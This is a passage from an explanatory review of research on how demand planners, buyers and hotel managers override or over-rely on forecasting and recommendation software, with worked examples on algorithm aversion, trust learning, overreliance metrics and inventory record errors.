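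Special events also damaged the software's reputation. If the company won a tender that the software knew nothing about, that month's forecast was visibly poor. Managers then trusted the software less in ordinary months too, when its errors were due to chance. (Distrust of machines may add to this, since McKinley and colleagues found that managers made larger adjustments when an AI system performed poorly.)

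Reacting to noise makes forecasts only slightly worse in any one month, which may be one reason planners keep doing it. Suppose demand for the cattle medicine varies randomly around 100 packs a month with a standard deviation of 20, and one month's sales don't help predict the next. A planner who forecasts 100 every month misses by 16 packs on average. A planner who moves the forecast halfway towards the latest month's sales does more work and misses by about 18, but nobody would notice a difference of two packs on a graph.

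*Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) describes an experiment on which cues people respond to. Participants received a baseline forecast for each of several retail products and adjusted it for a coming promotion. They also had past sales statistics and information suggesting that the promotion would do well or badly.

Participants used this information sensibly in some ways. They weighed good signs against bad ones and responded to additional information, though each further piece had less effect. But the size and timing of the last promotion, which the researchers considered extraneous, also strongly influenced them. Overall, participants underestimated how much promotions would raise sales.

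Planners are tempted to rely on the last promotion because it gives them an actual sales figure. Suppose the cattle medicine sold 160 packs in its last promotion, including 40 due to the promotion and 20 due to luck. A planner who raises the next forecast to 160 treats the luck as part of the promotion's effect. Averaging several promotions would remove much of the luck. If the company has promoted the product only once, that figure may be the best evidence available, but the planner is wrong to trust it so much.

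The underestimates are surprising because the manufacturer in Trapero and others' study often adjusted its forecasts too much for promotions. One possible reason for the difference is that company managers want their campaigns to succeed, whereas laboratory participants have no product to promote. The software's forecasts can also affect people's errors. Fahimnia and colleagues describe an experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which statistical forecasts that already included promotions nearly eliminated people's biases. But they also cite a 2023 study by Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes in which forecasters who had such forecasts often misread the information and adjusted too much.

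### Confusing the forecast with the stock target

A planner may also raise a forecast because running out of stock would be embarrassing. Fahimnia and colleagues tested this with 368 people in Australia and the Netherlands, most of whom had forecasting experience. Each participant made four forecasts, two of them for a week with a promotion. Each time, they saw 30 weeks of sales and forecast sales for the next week. The product was either a drink with a shelf life of nine months or bread with a shelf life of one day.

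The researchers asked participants for the most likely sales figure and explained that other departments would allow for stock requirements later. They also paid participants up to $10 for accuracy. Only some groups learned the retailer's service level, which is how often it aimed to meet all demand. The table gives the average bias, measured against a benchmark based on past sales and the usual effect of a promotion.

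| Service level shown | Drink, normal week | Drink, promotion | Bread, normal week | Bread, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −4.6% |
| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% | +5.1% | +5.9% |
| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% | +2.0% | −5.4% |

People who saw the 98.5% target made forecasts that were too high, even though they had clear instructions and a financial reason to ignore it. For the drink, the bias was about twice as large in promotion weeks. Unsold bread goes to waste within a day, but this did not reduce the bias.

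The bias is much smaller than a full safety margin. With a standard deviation of 20, about 143 packs of the cattle medicine would have to be in stock to meet all demand in 98.5% of months, but a 5% bias would only raise the forecast from 100 to 105. So people moved their forecasts only part of the way towards the stock target.

The results for the 85% target complicate this explanation. Meeting all demand 85% of the time requires more stock than average demand, so people who confused the forecast with the stock target should have forecast slightly too high, but the 85% target made no significant difference. Fahimnia and colleagues point out that 85% is low for this industry, and suggest that participants took it as a sign of a weak retailer whose promotions would fail. If so, some participants used the target as evidence about demand.

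### Pressure from people with something at stake

Some changes serve the interests of the planner or someone who can put pressure on them. At the pharmaceutical company, product managers could use the review meetings to push forecasts in directions that suited them. One said of the system that "no way can it have the market intelligence". The system did lack that knowledge, but this also meant that colleagues had little basis for challenging a change that a product manager said was based on market intelligence.

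Choi and her colleagues found clearer signs of outside pressure at the car-parts retailer described in FM magazine's article. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones, and its managers overrode the software about equally often for both. Only 7% of the overrides for the company's own stores were downward, compared with 37% for independent stores. A downward override generally meant not stocking a part that the software had recommended. Managers reported that independent owners were more careful with cash and suspected the software of being a sales ploy.

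The managers seem to have been giving the owners what they wanted, though independent stores may also differ in their customers or storage space. If the managers had only distrusted the software, they would probably have overridden it in the same direction for both kinds of store. The researchers judged that these decisions were worse because many of the rejected parts would probably have sold.

An independent owner may also have had a good reason to refuse. A recommendation that is good for the retailer can be bad for the store if the owner pays for a part that then sits on the shelf. One of the researchers' suggestions is to sell on consignment, where the store pays for a part only after a customer has bought it. This gives the owner less reason to press for a smaller range.

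### Why experience may not correct the habit

Planners could break these habits if they regularly saw how their changes affected accuracy, but most companies make this difficult. Many forecasters do not check their adjustments at all, and only 30% of forecasters in the 2007 survey used more than one measure of error. Sroginis notes in a thesis on demand forecasting that analysts typically adjust forecasts outside the forecasting system, which makes the changes hard to track and evaluate.

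More experienced people did not consistently do better in the service-level experiment either. People with one to five years in the industry were more biased than people with none, while those with more than five years did about as well as fresh graduates. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023) found that analysts at the car-parts retailer who specialised in choosing the product range made worse decisions than generalists. The generalists may have done better because they heard from a wider range of people. The same research found that human intervention helped mainly when analysts could gather varied information that the model lacked.

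Feedback may work better than experience alone. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an online hiring experiment by Dargnies and others in which the share of managers who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% after they received feedback on how well they had chosen.

A person can also fail to learn because the results of some decisions never become known. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, presents a mathematical model of this problem. Its main example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy, but the model also suits a buyer deciding which new car parts to stock. Suppose 20% of the parts on offer are worth stocking. A good program recommends 90% of the worthwhile parts and 10% of the others, while a poor program recommends 70% and 30%. The buyer, judging alone, would choose 80% and 20%, and does not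 know which program the company has bought.

For each part, the model goes through the same steps:

1. The program and the buyer each judge whether the part is worth stocking.
2. The buyer combines the two judgements, giving the program more weight the more likely it seems to be the good one, and stocks the part if its chance of success is high enough.
3. If the buyer stocks the part, its sales reveal whether the program was right, and the buyer's trust in the program rises or falls. If not, nobody finds out, and the buyer's trust stays the same.

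Suppose the program is good and the buyer has begun to follow it. Out of 100 parts, it recommends 26, of which 18 succeed and 8 fail. A good program is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely as a poor one to recommend a worthwhile part, so each success raises the odds that the program is good by that factor. But it is only 0.1/0.3, or a third, as likely to recommend a bad part, so each failure cuts the odds to a third. The total effect is:

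(0.9/0.7)^18 × (0.1/0.3)^8 ≈ 0.014

After 100 parts, the buyer's odds that the program is good would have fallen to about one-seventieth of their starting value, even though it is good. The buyer gives it no credit for the 72 bad parts it correctly rejected, because nobody stocked them and saw them fail.

As trust falls, the buyer relies on personal judgement again and stocks some parts that the program rejected. Many of these turn out not to be worth stocking, which shows that the program was right, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the buyer's trust never settles if the share of parts that are worthwhile is below a certain threshold, about 33% in this example. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* presents this as a reason people might keep overriding a good machine even if they have no inherent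 mistrust of machines.

When most parts are worth stocking, a buyer can make the opposite mistake. If 80% were, a poor program would produce 56 successes for every 6 failures, and a buyer who followed it could become certain that it was the good one. In a version of the model where the program's errors count for more than its successes, the buyer permanently rejects a good program if this bias is strong enough.

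These failures depend partly on how the buyer reasons. About 69% of the good program's recommendations succeed, compared with 37% of the poor program's, so a buyer who knew these rates could tell the programs apart using only the results for stocked parts. de Véricourt and Gurkan also show that the buyer would learn whether the program was good by correctly interpreting how often its judgement agreed with the buyer's own, even on parts that nobody stocked.

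The model applies better to stocking decisions than to forecasts. A merchant who drops a part never learns whether it would have sold, but a demand planner usually sees the month's sales whatever the forecast was. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that someone who always sees the outcome eventually learns whether the machine is better. Demand planners should therefore be able to learn this, except where a stockout hides the true demand. But they need a record of the system's forecasts, and nobody at the pharmaceutical company had saved one.

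Other assumptions also fit demand planning poorly. In the model, the machine never changes, but forecasters who keep adjusting their software's settings have no fixed machine to learn about. The machine is also either better or worse than the person in general, while a planner may do better than the software in promotion weeks and worse in ordinary ones. An accurate overall view of the software would not tell that planner when to override it. People in the model also always make the best choice for the case in front of them and never experiment. This is realistic for a biopsy, but a planner with 350 products could test the software by leaving 20 forecasts unchanged for a few months, at little risk.

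### The case for the planners

Companies need forecasts to be accurate, but they also need staff to accept them. When the pharmaceutical group introduced its new system, the central team met local staff to explain the new baseline and agree the final figures. A senior manager said this won their trust because they were "not just receiving a number from the top". Fildes and Goodwin argue that a system that improves forecasts, even if people use it imperfectly, may be better than an ideal one that they reject.

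This sense of ownership takes up managers' time, though the old review meetings at least improved accuracy. The forecasters' earlier changes to the baseline are harder to justify on these grounds, because the forecasters made them before most of the people whose support the company needed had seen the figures.

Adjusting forecasts may also help planners learn about their market. De Baets and Harvey, whom Fildes and Goodwin cite, suggest that planners who adjust forecasts get feedback they would miss if they accepted the software's figures. Planners may also worry about losing their skills, which a company will need when it launches a product with no sales history. But a planner can learn without changing the system forecast, by writing down a private forecast and comparing both with sales at the end of the month.

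Accountability is harder to replace. The company's old software gave no reasons for its forecasts, whereas a product manager could explain a changed figure to the finance department. Logistics once owned the forecasting process and marketing owned the forecasts, but senior management later insisted that everyone at the review meetings agree on the figures and own them jointly. Production, finance and marketing could then plan from the same number, which is useful even if the number is no more accurate. But nobody has to answer for a particular change. If a product manager's optimistic increase leads to excess stock, the manager can say that the whole meeting approved it.

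## Do planners distrust a forecast because a machine made it?

A high override rate is poor evidence that planners dislike taking advice from a machine. This dislike, called algorithm aversion, may be why they keep changing a good forecast, and if so, it should be strongest after they have seen the machine make mistakes. But managers at the pharmaceutical company praised their software and reworked its forecasts anyway, and a planner who changes a forecast because a rival's factory has closed would do the same if a colleague had made the forecast. To detect algorithm aversion, researchers have to keep the forecast the same and change only what people believe about its source, or let people choose between a person and a machine of known accuracy.

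### People who saw the algorithm make mistakes

Much of the debate goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three of them, participants used details from real business-school students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. In most of the experiments, different groups of participants first saw the model's accuracy, their own accuracy, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

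People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. But in all four experiments that tested the effect of seeing the model's results, participants who had seen them were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not. In three of the four, the effect was statistically significant even among people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster.

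Participants had expected the model to be far more accurate than it was. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen only the model's results expected about 15. It actually got 6 right. Expectations of human forecasters also halved, from about 17 states to 8, among people who had seen only their own results. So participants noticed human mistakes too, but across the experiments only their confidence in the model fell consistently. They also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may have made a human error seem less serious.

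Some of the reluctance came from people's confidence in their own forecasts. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, fewer chose the model than under stricter payment rules. They trusted the model about as much, but trusted themselves more because the task seemed easier. The same may have happened in the convenience stores, where managers followed the ordering system least when demand was steady.

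Unlike these participants, a planner may have information that the model lacks. Because the participants had none, they lost money on average when they chose their own forecasts over the model's. A planner can also accept most forecasts and change a few, while the participants had to choose one forecaster for the whole paid task. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

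### People who preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. In most of their experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

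For example, if a planner forecasts 100 packs of the cattle medicine, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110, the weight on advice is 10 / 40, or 25%.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm weighted it 45% on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. People also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted romantic attraction.

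The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues gave people no information about the algorithm's past accuracy. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model's results also tended to prefer it, or had no clear preference. People can start with a good opinion of an algorithm and lose it when they see its errors.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's past results. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and in the other, 66% chose it over their own. The algorithm was the same in both groups, so the 22-percentage-point difference reflects people's attachment to their own judgement.

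Planners usually see the system's errors every month and compare its forecasts with their own opinion, so they are closer to the conditions in which people turn away from algorithms. They also have professional experience, which seems to make people less open to advice of any kind. When Logg and colleagues tested 70 people who worked in American national security, these professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. Given the algorithm's advice, they forecast less accurately than the general public did. If the researchers had tested only the algorithm's advice, they might have concluded that these professionals distrusted machines.

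More recent evidence does not point to a general preference for humans or algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between the two in various settings were about equally divided. After learning something about the algorithm, many switched to it, though many others did not.

### The same forecast from an expert or a statistical method

A direct test in forecasting used a method similar to Logg and colleagues' but produced the opposite result. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) asked people to forecast stock prices, then gave them advice consisting of a single figure and a range. Participants could then adjust their forecasts. Everyone received the same advice, but one group thought it came from a human expert and the other thought it came from a statistical method.

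The advice improved accuracy in both groups, but people gave it much less weight when they thought it was statistical. In the cattle medicine example, a planner who starts at 100 packs and receives advice of 140 might move to 120 if they think the advice came from an expert, but only to 110 if they think it came from a statistical method.

The most likely reason for the conflict with Logg and colleagues is that the human advice came from different kinds of people. Önkal and colleagues compared the statistical method with an expert, while most of the later experiments compared the algorithm with ordinary participants. A person could reasonably trust an expert most, then an algorithm, then a stranger. Participants might also have assumed that an expert on shares had heard news that a statistical method would miss. That assumption would have been wrong, because the advice was identical, but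 it would not have been a prejudice against machines. The experiments were also ten years apart and concerned different subjects.

In another experiment, Önkal and colleagues gave participants advice from two sources. When both sources were supposedly experts, or both were supposedly statistical methods, the advice had the same influence. When people thought they had one of each, they paid much more attention to the expert.

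Review meetings at the pharmaceutical company resembled this last situation, with the system forecast on the screen and a product manager in the room. Even planners who would accept the software's forecast when working alone might give it less weight in such a meeting, because a credible person offers an alternative. But participants in the experiment with a single source discounted the software's forecast without any rival expert, so direct comparison cannot fully explain the effect.

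How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on what they believe went into it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Greiner and others in which participants estimated Airbnb prices. Participants relied more on an algorithm when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise, and the effect was stronger among those on fixed pay.

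### A retailer replaces its forecasting model with AI

When a company buys new forecasting software, its planners usually compare a new algorithm with an old one, rather than a machine with a person. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius studied this change in two laboratory experiments and in 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer.

In the laboratory, the researchers varied whether participants believed a forecast came from AI or a conventional model, and whether its performance was poor or improving. They then measured how much participants adjusted the forecasts. At the retailer, they used a change the company had made for its own purposes, which they call a quasi-natural field experiment. The results were similar in both settings for performance, but not for the direct effect of AI.

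| Result | Laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Larger adjustments to AI forecasts, apart from the effect of performance | No significant difference | Yes |
| Adjustments depended on performance | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger reaction to poor performance when the forecast came from AI | Yes | Yes |

A simplified equation shows how the label can matter in one way and not in another:

size of adjustment = a + b × AI + c × poor performance + d × AI × poor performance

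"AI" is 1 for an AI forecast and 0 for a conventional one, and "poor performance" is 1 when the system has been doing badly. The coefficient b is the direct effect of the label, c is the effect of poor performance, and d is the extra reaction to poor performance when the forecast comes from AI.

As an invented example, suppose a is 4 packs, b is 0, c is 6 and d is 4. After a good run, a planner changes either kind of forecast by 4 packs. After a poor run, the planner changes a conventional forecast by 10 packs and an AI forecast by 14. In the laboratory, too, the label mattered mainly when the system did badly. At the retailer, b was also above zero, meaning that planners changed AI forecasts more than conventional ones even after a good run.

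According to McKinley and colleagues, people react more strongly to poor forecasts from AI systems because they know these systems use a lot of data and complex methods, and so expect more of them. This fits the earlier airline experiment, in which people expected the model to get 30 states exactly right. A company that advertises its new system as a breakthrough may therefore make its planners less tolerant of the first bad month.

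A stronger reaction can improve a forecast, since the retailer's planners generally moved forecasts in the right direction. If a system forecasts 130 packs of the cattle medicine when demand is 100, a planner who is harder on AI and cuts 14 packs is off by 16, while one who cuts 10 is off by 20. The stronger reaction does harm when the system's recent errors were bad luck. If the next forecast is a correct 100, the same cuts create errors of 14 and 10.

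Planners adjusted the forecasts less as the algorithm improved. A fixed dislike of AI would not explain this, because people who rejected the forecasts on principle would have no reason to change them less when they became more accurate.

### What else changed at the retailer?

The larger adjustments to AI forecasts at the retailer are harder to interpret than the laboratory results, because the company introduced a new model that made different errors, rather than just relabelling the same forecasts. Controlling for average accuracy may not remove the effect of this difference. Suppose the old system forecasts 110 packs every month for a medicine that sells 100, while the new one forecasts 100 in five months and 160 in the sixth. Both miss by an average of 10 packs a month. A planner who accepts any forecast within 20 packs of normal sales would leave the old system's forecasts alone but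 cut the new system's 160-pack forecast by 60. The average adjustment would rise from zero to 10 packs a month, even if the planner did not know that the new system used AI.

The planners also lost what they had learned about the old model. A planner who knows that a system always forecasts too high in January can make a small, routine correction. That correction may be wrong for new software, and the planner has to learn where the new system errs. Brau says in McKinley and colleagues' summary that planning processes usually adjust until they work reasonably well, and that a new technology can disrupt them. If the new software accounts for the weather and the old software didn't, planners may also keep adjusting for it themselves and count its effect twice, as the grocery retailer's planners did.

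Novelty could also have increased the adjustments. People tend to check unfamiliar software closely, and the retailer's planners might have done the same with a new conventional model. Novelty wears off, possibly at the same time as the algorithm improves, so some of the decline in adjustments may have come from familiarity. The laboratory result is more convincing on this point because the researchers controlled the algorithm's performance.

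Timing could also distort the comparison if most of the AI forecasts came after most of the conventional ones. Planners have more reason to change forecasts in a year with unusual promotions or supply problems, whichever software they use. Comparing planners who switched with similar planners who kept the old system during the same months would remove much of this problem, but it would not separate the effect of the AI label from the effects of the new model's errors or its novelty.

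The large sample does not solve any of these problems, and it makes even very small differences statistically significant. If the observations were independent and evenly divided between the two systems, and adjustments had a standard deviation of 20 packs, a difference of about a tenth of a pack would be significant. The same planners and products appear repeatedly, so the difference would have to be larger than that. But adjustments that were "significantly greater" may still have differed by too little to affect stock.

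The retailer's result may still be a sign of distrust. Participants in a laboratory know that the software will not take their jobs, while a planner may see an AI system as a replacement. In the 2015 experiments, people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, though they are cautious because the comparison is between separate experiments. The laboratory experiments could therefore have missed an effect that exists at work. The lack of a significant difference in the laboratory also does not prove that the label had no direct effect.

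### Distrust of machines or a response to errors?

The evidence suggests that demand planners respond mainly to how well a forecast performs, though they are somewhat harder on AI when it performs badly. "Algorithm aversion" is therefore a poor general description of them. In the laboratory, the AI label had no significant effect of its own, and planners at the retailer changed the forecasts less as the forecasts improved. The bakery staff also quickly came to rely on their new AI forecasts.

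Most workplace evidence of real aversion to machines comes from jobs other than planning. In one study, researchers randomised whether a dispatcher told truck drivers that it was a chatbot, and the disclosure made drivers less engaged. But talking with a dispatcher is very different from reading a column of forecasts, so planners may not react the same way.

Aversion to algorithms may also fade with use. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a financial-market experiment by Kormylo and others in which any initial aversion disappeared quickly. When there was a risk of betrayal, participants rejected advice from human experts, apparently for emotional reasons, and earned 20% less as a result. They did not reject advice from algorithms in this way.

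Why planners distrust a forecast affects what a company should do. If planners disliked AI in itself, it might help to describe the system as a statistical model or to stress the role of human experts in building it. If they mainly respond to errors, the company would do better to improve the forecasts, tell planners how accurate to expect them to be, and compare them with the planners' own record. Renaming the system would help only with the extra reaction to poor performance that comes from calling it AI.

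A company could find out which explanation fits its own staff by running two systems for a few months. It would randomly choose which products the new system forecasts, and tell planners that both systems are in use but not which one made each forecast. If planners still made larger adjustments to the new system's forecasts, the cause would have to be the numbers, not the AI label.

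## When do people follow a recommendation they should have rejected?

Planners who trust the software too much accept bad recommendations. Overreliance means following a recommendation that the person had the information to reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines it more broadly as accepting any incorrect advice. That definition suits a quiz with right and wrong answers, but it doesn't suit demand forecasts, because nearly all of them turn out to be at least slightly wrong. If a planner approves a forecast of 100 packs of the cattle medicine, and demand reaches 130 because a rival's factory burns down the next day, the approval was not a mistake, because the planner could not have known about the fire.

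Some bad recommendations are easy to recognise. In an example from Baek and colleagues, an ordering rule recommended buying no more of an H&M top because it counted 936 units as already on their way. A more realistic count was 390, and demand was about 230 per period. Anyone who knew that many of the 936 units were unlikely to arrive had good reason to reject the recommendation.

### Two teams with the same override rate

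Suppose two teams each receive 200 recommendations, of which 160 are good and 40 are wrong in ways the team could recognise.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 150 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overreliance (share of bad advice followed) | 75% | 50% |
| Underreliance (share of good advice rejected) | 6% | 0% |

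Both teams override 20 recommendations, but team A follows 30 bad ones and rejects 10 good ones. It therefore makes 40 wrong decisions, the same number as if it had accepted every recommendation. Team B makes 20, if it replaces each bad recommendation it rejects with a good decision.

A low override rate does limit how many bad recommendations a team can have rejected. Each team made only 20 overrides, so neither could have rejected more than half of the 40 bad recommendations. But a manager can calculate this limit only if they know how many recommendations were bad, and a high override rate doesn't guarantee good judgement. A team that overrode 100 of the 200 recommendations at random would still follow about 20 bad ones and would reject about 80 good ones.

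### What would the person have done without the advice?

Even a count of the wrong recommendations that planners accepted can overstate their reliance on the system, because a planner might have made the same mistake alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people who agree with an AI system may have relied on it or may already have held the same view. Researchers therefore often ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, as Logg and colleagues did, and then check whether they change it.

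*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of this kind. They cover only cases where the person and the advice first disagreed and one of them was right:

good use of advice = switched to correct advice / (switched to correct advice + kept own wrong answer)

good use of own judgement = kept own correct answer / (kept own correct answer + switched to wrong advice)

Suppose a planner's initial decision differs from the software's recommendation on 70 orders. The software is right about 50 of them, and the planner switches on 35 of those, so good use of advice is 70%. The planner is right about the other 20 but keeps the original decision on only 8, so good use of own judgement is 40%. This planner's larger problem is overreliance, since they switched from a correct decision to a wrong one on 12 of those 20 orders, or 60%.

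*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. That share rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement between programs can also mislead supply-chain staff. For example, a forecasting program may predict low demand and an ordering program may recommend a small order because both use the same faulty sales record.

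Companies rarely know what planners would have decided alone, but they can estimate it with a comparison group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for datasets that don't record people's first decisions. Suppose 8 out of 10 planners who see no recommendation would order more than the software proposes, but only 4 out of 10 do so after seeing its figure. The advice has then changed half of the decisions it could have changed. Comparing this rate for good and bad advice shows whether planners can tell the two apart. To use the method, a company would have to hide the software's figure from some randomly chosen planners for a small sample of products.

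### Accepting advice when the queue is long

Planners with hundreds of orders to review have little time to form their own opinion of each one. *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2025) tested how people use an algorithm under similar time pressure. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers who waited in a queue. They saw how each customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. The algorithm used the same four ratings and a database of other people's tastes, and participants could select its choice with one click.

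Participants earned more when the customer liked the joke and when the whole wait was short. For example, a customer who waited 23.5 seconds and rated the joke 6.5 on a scale from −10 to 10 earned them 16 cents. They worked for five rounds of five minutes. In the busy version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. The researchers compared busy and quieter queues, and gave participants a better algorithm, a worse one or none. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

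In *Algorithm Reliance*, participants were more willing to use the advice when the algorithm was better, which was sensible, but also when the queue was busier. A long queue is a good reason to save time, but it is no evidence that the advice is right. Participants with the worse algorithm made slightly poorer recommendations than those with none, which is evidence that they relied on it too much.

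People can weigh an algorithm's advice carefully, accept it without studying the ratings, or do something in between. Weighing it means studying the ratings, forming an opinion and comparing that opinion with the algorithm's choice, which can take longer than working alone. In the experiment, participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the queue was busy and they had the better algorithm. This group increasingly accepted the algorithm's choices by default in the later rounds.

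Participants received no accuracy score for the algorithm, so they had to judge it by using it, which *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* calls "learning by using". The screen showed what they had earned from the last customer, so they could see how well a joke had done, but not whether another joke would have done better. Someone who always clicks the button also stops comparing the algorithm's choices with their own, and could be slow to notice if a good algorithm got worse, for example after a company changed its suppliers. The experiment compared better and worse algorithms, so it did not test this directly.

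Accepting advice without checking it can be the right choice when the software is good. Suppose a check costs 2 in staff time and always catches a bad order, which saves 60. If 20% of orders are bad, each check saves 12 on average, well above its cost. If only 1% are bad, it saves 0.60, which is less than it costs. But if a mistake on an order would cost 6,000, the same check saves 60 on average even at 1%. A planner with good software should therefore accept most small orders unchecked and still check the large ones.

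### When keeping the old price is easiest

Hotel managers face a similar choice when software recommends room prices. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels over about 14 months, using nearly six million daily records. For a given room and arrival date, the recommended price changed about once every seven days, while managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days. When they changed it, they chose exactly the recommended price about 84% of the time. This rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%.

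Garcia and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which attention is costly. The manager has three options:

1. Keep the current price, which takes no effort.
2. Pay some attention to the price. This brings relevant facts to mind, such as the chef being on leave, and the manager can then copy the recommendation with one click.
3. Think harder, at a further cost, to use more private information and set any price.

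The company that supplies the software does not bear the manager's costs, so it wants prices to change more often than the manager does. It can achieve this by exaggerating its recommendations, because a larger recommended change is more likely to get the manager's attention. The researchers estimate that the software overstated the changes it considered best by about 20%. In the model, managers know about the exaggeration but often copy the recommended price anyway, because working out a better one takes too much effort.

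Suppose a room is priced at 100 euros and the best price is 110, but the software recommends 112. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the pricing error, so keeping the current price gives a loss of 10² = 100 units, while copying the recommendation gives a loss of only 2² = 4. Now suppose the chef is away, which lowers the best price to 104. Copying the recommendation then gives a loss of 8² = 64 units, while keeping the current price gives a loss of 4² = 16. A manager who knows the chef is away and still copies the recommendation is overrelying on the software.

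The main problem at these hotels was that managers changed prices too rarely, not that they relied too much on the recommendations. According to the model, managers avoided only 1% to 3% of the loss they would have suffered by never changing a price. Letting the algorithm set prices would have avoided 4% to 36% of that loss, and about 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often. But no hotel handed over its pricing, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions. At three of the hotels, most of the variation in the best price came from factors that only the manager could find out about, which full automation would have missed.

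Garcia and colleagues name restocking as another task where people can easily stick with a default, and the special issue's editors also extend the result to restocking, though neither group tested it. Paying attention probably takes effort there too, since a store manager with useful information may be too busy to use it. But the resulting mistake depends on what happens when the manager does nothing. If the software needs approval for each order, an order the manager ignores is never placed, and the manager has underused the software's advice. If the software sends every order that nobody stops, a busy manager relies on it too much, because orders that should have been stopped go out as well.

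The settings also differ in how quickly people notice a mistake. An old room price can go unnoticed on a website for weeks, while a store that fails to reorder milk has an empty shelf within days. The motive to exaggerate may be weaker in a retailer's own ordering software, because the retailer bears the cost of its bad orders.

### Orders based on stock that is not there

Replenishment software subtracts recorded stock from a target, so an error in the record becomes an error in the order. Suppose a store's records show 12 portions of a ready meal, and the software reorders when the figure drops below 10. If thieves have taken all 12, nobody can buy one, so the record stays at 12 and the software never reorders. Researchers call this inventory freezing.

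Inventory records are often wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, a 2008 study by DeHoratius and Raman, found errors in 65% of nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found errors in about the same share of roughly 24,000 SKU records from 11 stores of a British supermarket chain. Where the record was too high, the median error was three units, or 33%.

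The researchers compared sales in a store that had counted all its stock with sales in a similar store that had not. Counting raised sales by about 11% over two months. All of the gain came from products whose records had overstated the stock, as expected if the software had not been reordering them. According to Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record*, the gain was larger in the second month, and almost three times as large for perishable goods as for others.

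The 11% is a rough estimate because it comes from one pair of stores, and anything else that changed in either store could have affected it. An earlier simulation by DeHoratius and Raman estimated the sales lost to inventory freezing at about 1%, though they considered this a minimum. Staff also tidied the store before the count and returned misplaced goods to their shelves, which could have raised sales by itself. But tidying should also have helped products with accurate records, and their sales did not rise.

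The study gives good evidence that wrong records lead to lost sales, but it did not test whether anyone had noticed the errors. A planner at head office who sees 12 portions on the screen has no obvious reason to reject the software's decision not to order. A shelf stacker can see the gap on the shelf but may have no way to change the order. If neither employee has both the information and the authority to correct the order, the problem lies in the company's records and communication rather than in overreliance on the software.

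A planner can sometimes suspect from sales figures that a stock record is wrong. If a product normally sells three units a day and its sales vary at random, the chance of selling nothing on two given consecutive days is only about 1 in 400. For a product that sells one unit every five days, the chance of five days without a sale is about 37%. In a 2016 field experiment by Chuang and others, described by Rekik and colleagues, a model detected suspicious runs of days without sales and triggered stock checks for eight SKUs. Sales rose afterwards. A planner who had seen such a run for a fast-selling product and still trusted the record would have been relying too much on the software.

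People seem to catch more of these errors when they have a reason to look. Higher sales usually create more opportunities for error, but products on promotion at the British chain had more accurate records, probably because staff check promoted goods more closely.

### A bad forecast or a failure to question it?

A sudden change in demand can make a forecast based on past sales badly wrong, but people's judgment is not always better. Alibaba's buyers placed panic orders during the Covid-19 lockdowns, and they might have made the algorithm's orders worse if they had been able to overrule it.

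The bakery staff who quickly came to rely on AI forecasts are a more plausible case of overreliance, since sales fell as the forecasts became lower. If the forecasts were too low, the system was at fault, and the staff overrelied on it only if they could see the problem, for example because bread kept selling out at noon and customers kept asking for more. The sales figures alone don't show whether they could.

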